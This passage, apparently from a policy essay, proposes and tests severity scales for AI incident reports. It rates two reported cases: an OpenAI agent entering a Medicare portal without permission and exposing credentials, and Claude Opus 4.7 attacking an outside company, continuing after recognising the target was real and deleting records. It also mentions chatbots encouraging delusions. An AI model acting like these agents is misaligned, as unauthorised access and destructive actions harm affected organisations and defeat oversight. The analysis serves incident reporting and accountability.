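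The two incidents are the OpenAI agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal and Claude Opus 4.7's attack on an outside company, which was one of three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. The Opus case is arguably the most serious of Anthropic's three, because the model continued after recognising that its target was real and because it deleted records. The ratings use only facts that the companies and the Australian government have published.

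| Field | Medicare portal | Outside company |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | 2: internal files and credentials exposed, portal closed | 3: user data downloaded in bulk, records deleted |
| Harm that could have followed | 3: further access with the credentials | 3: a leak of the user data |
| People or systems affected | 1: one agency, and no personal information according to the government | 2: one company, and a database with several hundred rows |
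| Reversibility | 2: the government had to move its data | 3: provisional, since the company may have had copies of the deleted records |
| Authority | 3: entered without permission | 4: carried on after recognising that the target was real |
| **Highest value** | **3** | **4** |
| **Sum** | **11** | **15** |
| Confidence in the cause | suspected: the agent was pursuing a research question | suspected: biased reasoning and recklessness |
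| Event | 18 June | before 23 July |
| Discovery | by 12 August | by 24 July |
| Notification | 10 September | 27 July, to the two of the three organisations it could reach |
| Correction | 28 September | 31 August and September |

The Opus case is worse by either method. But a more cautious rater might reason that the agent in the portal case took credentials from the agency that runs a whole country's public health insurance, and that patients' records could have been next. That rater would score the harm that could have followed as a 5. The portal's highest value would then be 5, one above the Opus case's, while its sum would be only 13, still two below. The ranking would depend on whether the rater used the highest value or the sum.

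Australian accident investigators would probably reject the rating of 5, since they are told to imagine the most realistic outcome, not the worst. To decide whether the rating is right, a rater would need to know what those credentials gave access to, and Services Australia is better placed to answer that than OpenAI.

The sum looks steadier in this comparison, but it has a worse defect. Suppose a chatbot's advice leads one person to take a fatal overdose. The ratings might be 5 for harm done, 5 for harm that could have followed, 1 for people affected, 5 for reversibility and 0 for authority. The highest value is 5 and the sum is:

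5 + 5 + 1 + 5 + 0 = 16

That is one point more than the total for a company that lost some records. If a rater gave the Opus case a 4 for reversibility, because nobody can prove that every copy of the user data is gone, the two would tie. In a sum, a handful of middling scores can count as much as a death. Adding the scores also makes sense only if the levels are evenly spaced, and nothing in the anchors shows that they are. A sixth field would change the totals again.

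Doshi uses the highest value for this reason and also reports how many categories of risky language an answer contains. Something similar would work here. The Opus case would be "4, for authority, with four of five fields at 3 or above", and the portal would be "3, for possible harm and authority, with two of five fields at 3 or above". Readers could then see what drove the rating, and any disagreement about the portal would be about one field.

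The combined rating excludes confidence and dates. Late notice made the Medicare incident worse for the agency, but a grave incident is still grave when a company reports it in three days. Counting dates toward the rating would let prompt notice offset serious harm.

### Objections

Companies will want their incidents rated just below any severity level that has consequences. Numerical thresholds are easier to check than adjectives, and Gomez and colleagues recommend as a model the EU's rules on digital failures at financial firms, which set thresholds such as more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients affected, or a disruption of more than 24 hours. But a firm can still declare an outage over at 23 hours. Two measures would reduce the incentive to do this. The duty to report could stay separate from the severity level, as in the Australian rules for aviation. Regulators could also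 re-rate a random sample of reports and publish how often each company's rating was lower than theirs. One or two low ratings may be honest mistakes, but it would be hard to excuse a company for ratings that are nearly always lower.

A number can also make an incident seem better understood than it is. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* that precise severity scores for AI harms are often arbitrary, and that ranked categories are more reliable when the data are poor. A standard should therefore use whole levels and avoid averaging across fields. Early ratings should be ranges. A first report on the portal could have given "at least 3" for authority and "0 to 3" for harm done, which is less satisfying than a single figure but would not have needed a retraction.

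Lawyers will object that a rating is an admission, and the objection is strong, because a company that gives itself a 4 for authority has written that its model probably knew it was breaking in. Paper Notes' *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a summary of a study of reporting systems in nine industries, describes a conflict between encouraging voluntary reports and punishing what they reveal. Few systems try to do both, and separate ones may be needed. Companies would then have to give the affected party and the regulator a list of facts, and an independent body would give the rating. Courts could use the facts, but lawmakers could bar them from using the rating as proof of fault, as already happens with the conclusions of some safety investigations. The company would have little to gain from arguing over the level, but it would still have reasons to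 leave out facts, which only penalties for omission can counter.

A scale for events fits poorly with small harms spread over many people. According to Gomez and colleagues, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour at its peak. Each image might rate 2 or 3 on its own, but they can be rated together as one incident because they had one cause. This doesn't work for harm that has no start or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. (The true total must be higher, since OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning or intent alone was about twice as high.) Treating this as a continuing incident would mean a permanent alarm, but otherwise it would never be reported.

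The paper's solution comes from finance, where banks track their losses from fraud and raise an alarm when these exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously and report abnormal increases. This is sensible, but the paper does not discuss one drawback. The level of harm when measurement begins would become the baseline, so a company whose product harmed the same number of people every week would have nothing to report. Companies would therefore also have to publish the absolute count. They also hold nearly all the data, and their current figures come from one-off studies that use different categories.

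Gomez and colleagues also note that the same content harms some people more than others. For example, a chatbot that encourages a delusion is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis. They suggest adjusting severity for vulnerability. It would be simpler to record who the victims were as part of the count of people affected, because an adjustment gives raters one more thing to disagree about.

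Neither the developer nor the affected party can fully rate an incident alone. Developers see the logs first and have the least incentive to report, while the people who can judge the harm often don't know that anything has happened. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was the better source on what the agent did and whether it recognised a limit, and Services Australia was the better source on what the files and credentials were worth. Each could rate its own part, and an independent party could then set the overall level. Dixon and Frase want an agency like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, to examine significant AI incidents. Until one exists, the easiest improvement is to publish the company's and the affected party's ratings side by side, with the names of those who gave them.

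### Testing a draft scale

Severity scales are easy to write, and the examples above show that writing one does little to prove it works. A test would begin with a fixed set of perhaps 40 written cases. These could include Gomez and colleagues' ten, since most have entries in the AI Incident Database. The set should include near misses, slow harms without a clear beginning, and several cases close to a boundary between levels. It should also include routine incidents, because a scale that works only on famous disasters is not much use to a regulator who handles many reports.

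Fifteen people would rate every case alone, with five each from AI companies, regulators and organisations that an AI incident has affected. That gives 600 ratings for each field. The designers would calculate Krippendorff's alpha separately for each one:

α = 1 − (*D*ₒ / *D*ₑ)

Here *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between raters, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement that would result if they had assigned the same ratings at random. If *D*ₒ is 0.3 and *D*ₑ is 1.5, alpha is 0.8.

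The designers should set the target for rater agreement before anyone rates a case. Researchers who use alpha often require 0.8 and accept 0.67 for tentative conclusions. A field that triggers a legal duty should reach 0.8, which is demanding, since neither Doshi's AI raters nor the hospital staff who classified medication errors did so. If a field falls short, the designers should write new anchors and test them on new cases, because raters who have already discussed the old cases will agree on them because of that discussion rather than the new anchors.

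A trial of the scale would also need to test whether wording changes the ratings. Each case would have two versions with identical facts, one worded like the company's statement and the other like the affected party's, and each rater would see only one. If the scale works, both groups should choose the same levels about equally often. If raters who read "identified a way to access the server" choose lower levels than those who read "broke into the server", the anchors are not keeping wording from affecting the ratings.

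The other test concerns time. Raters would first see only what was public on the day of the first notice and give a range of severity levels, then see the final account and give a single level. The final level should usually fall inside the range. Ranges that are always 0 to 5 would pass this test but be uninformative, so the designers would also have to report how wide the ranges were. Some of the raters should repeat the exercise several months later, as in Wunder and colleagues' survey.

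A scale that passed would still need a trial in use. Regulators could attach the ratings to a random half of the notices sent to affected organisations in a year, then compare how soon organisations in the two groups changed their passwords, checked their records or called the company back.
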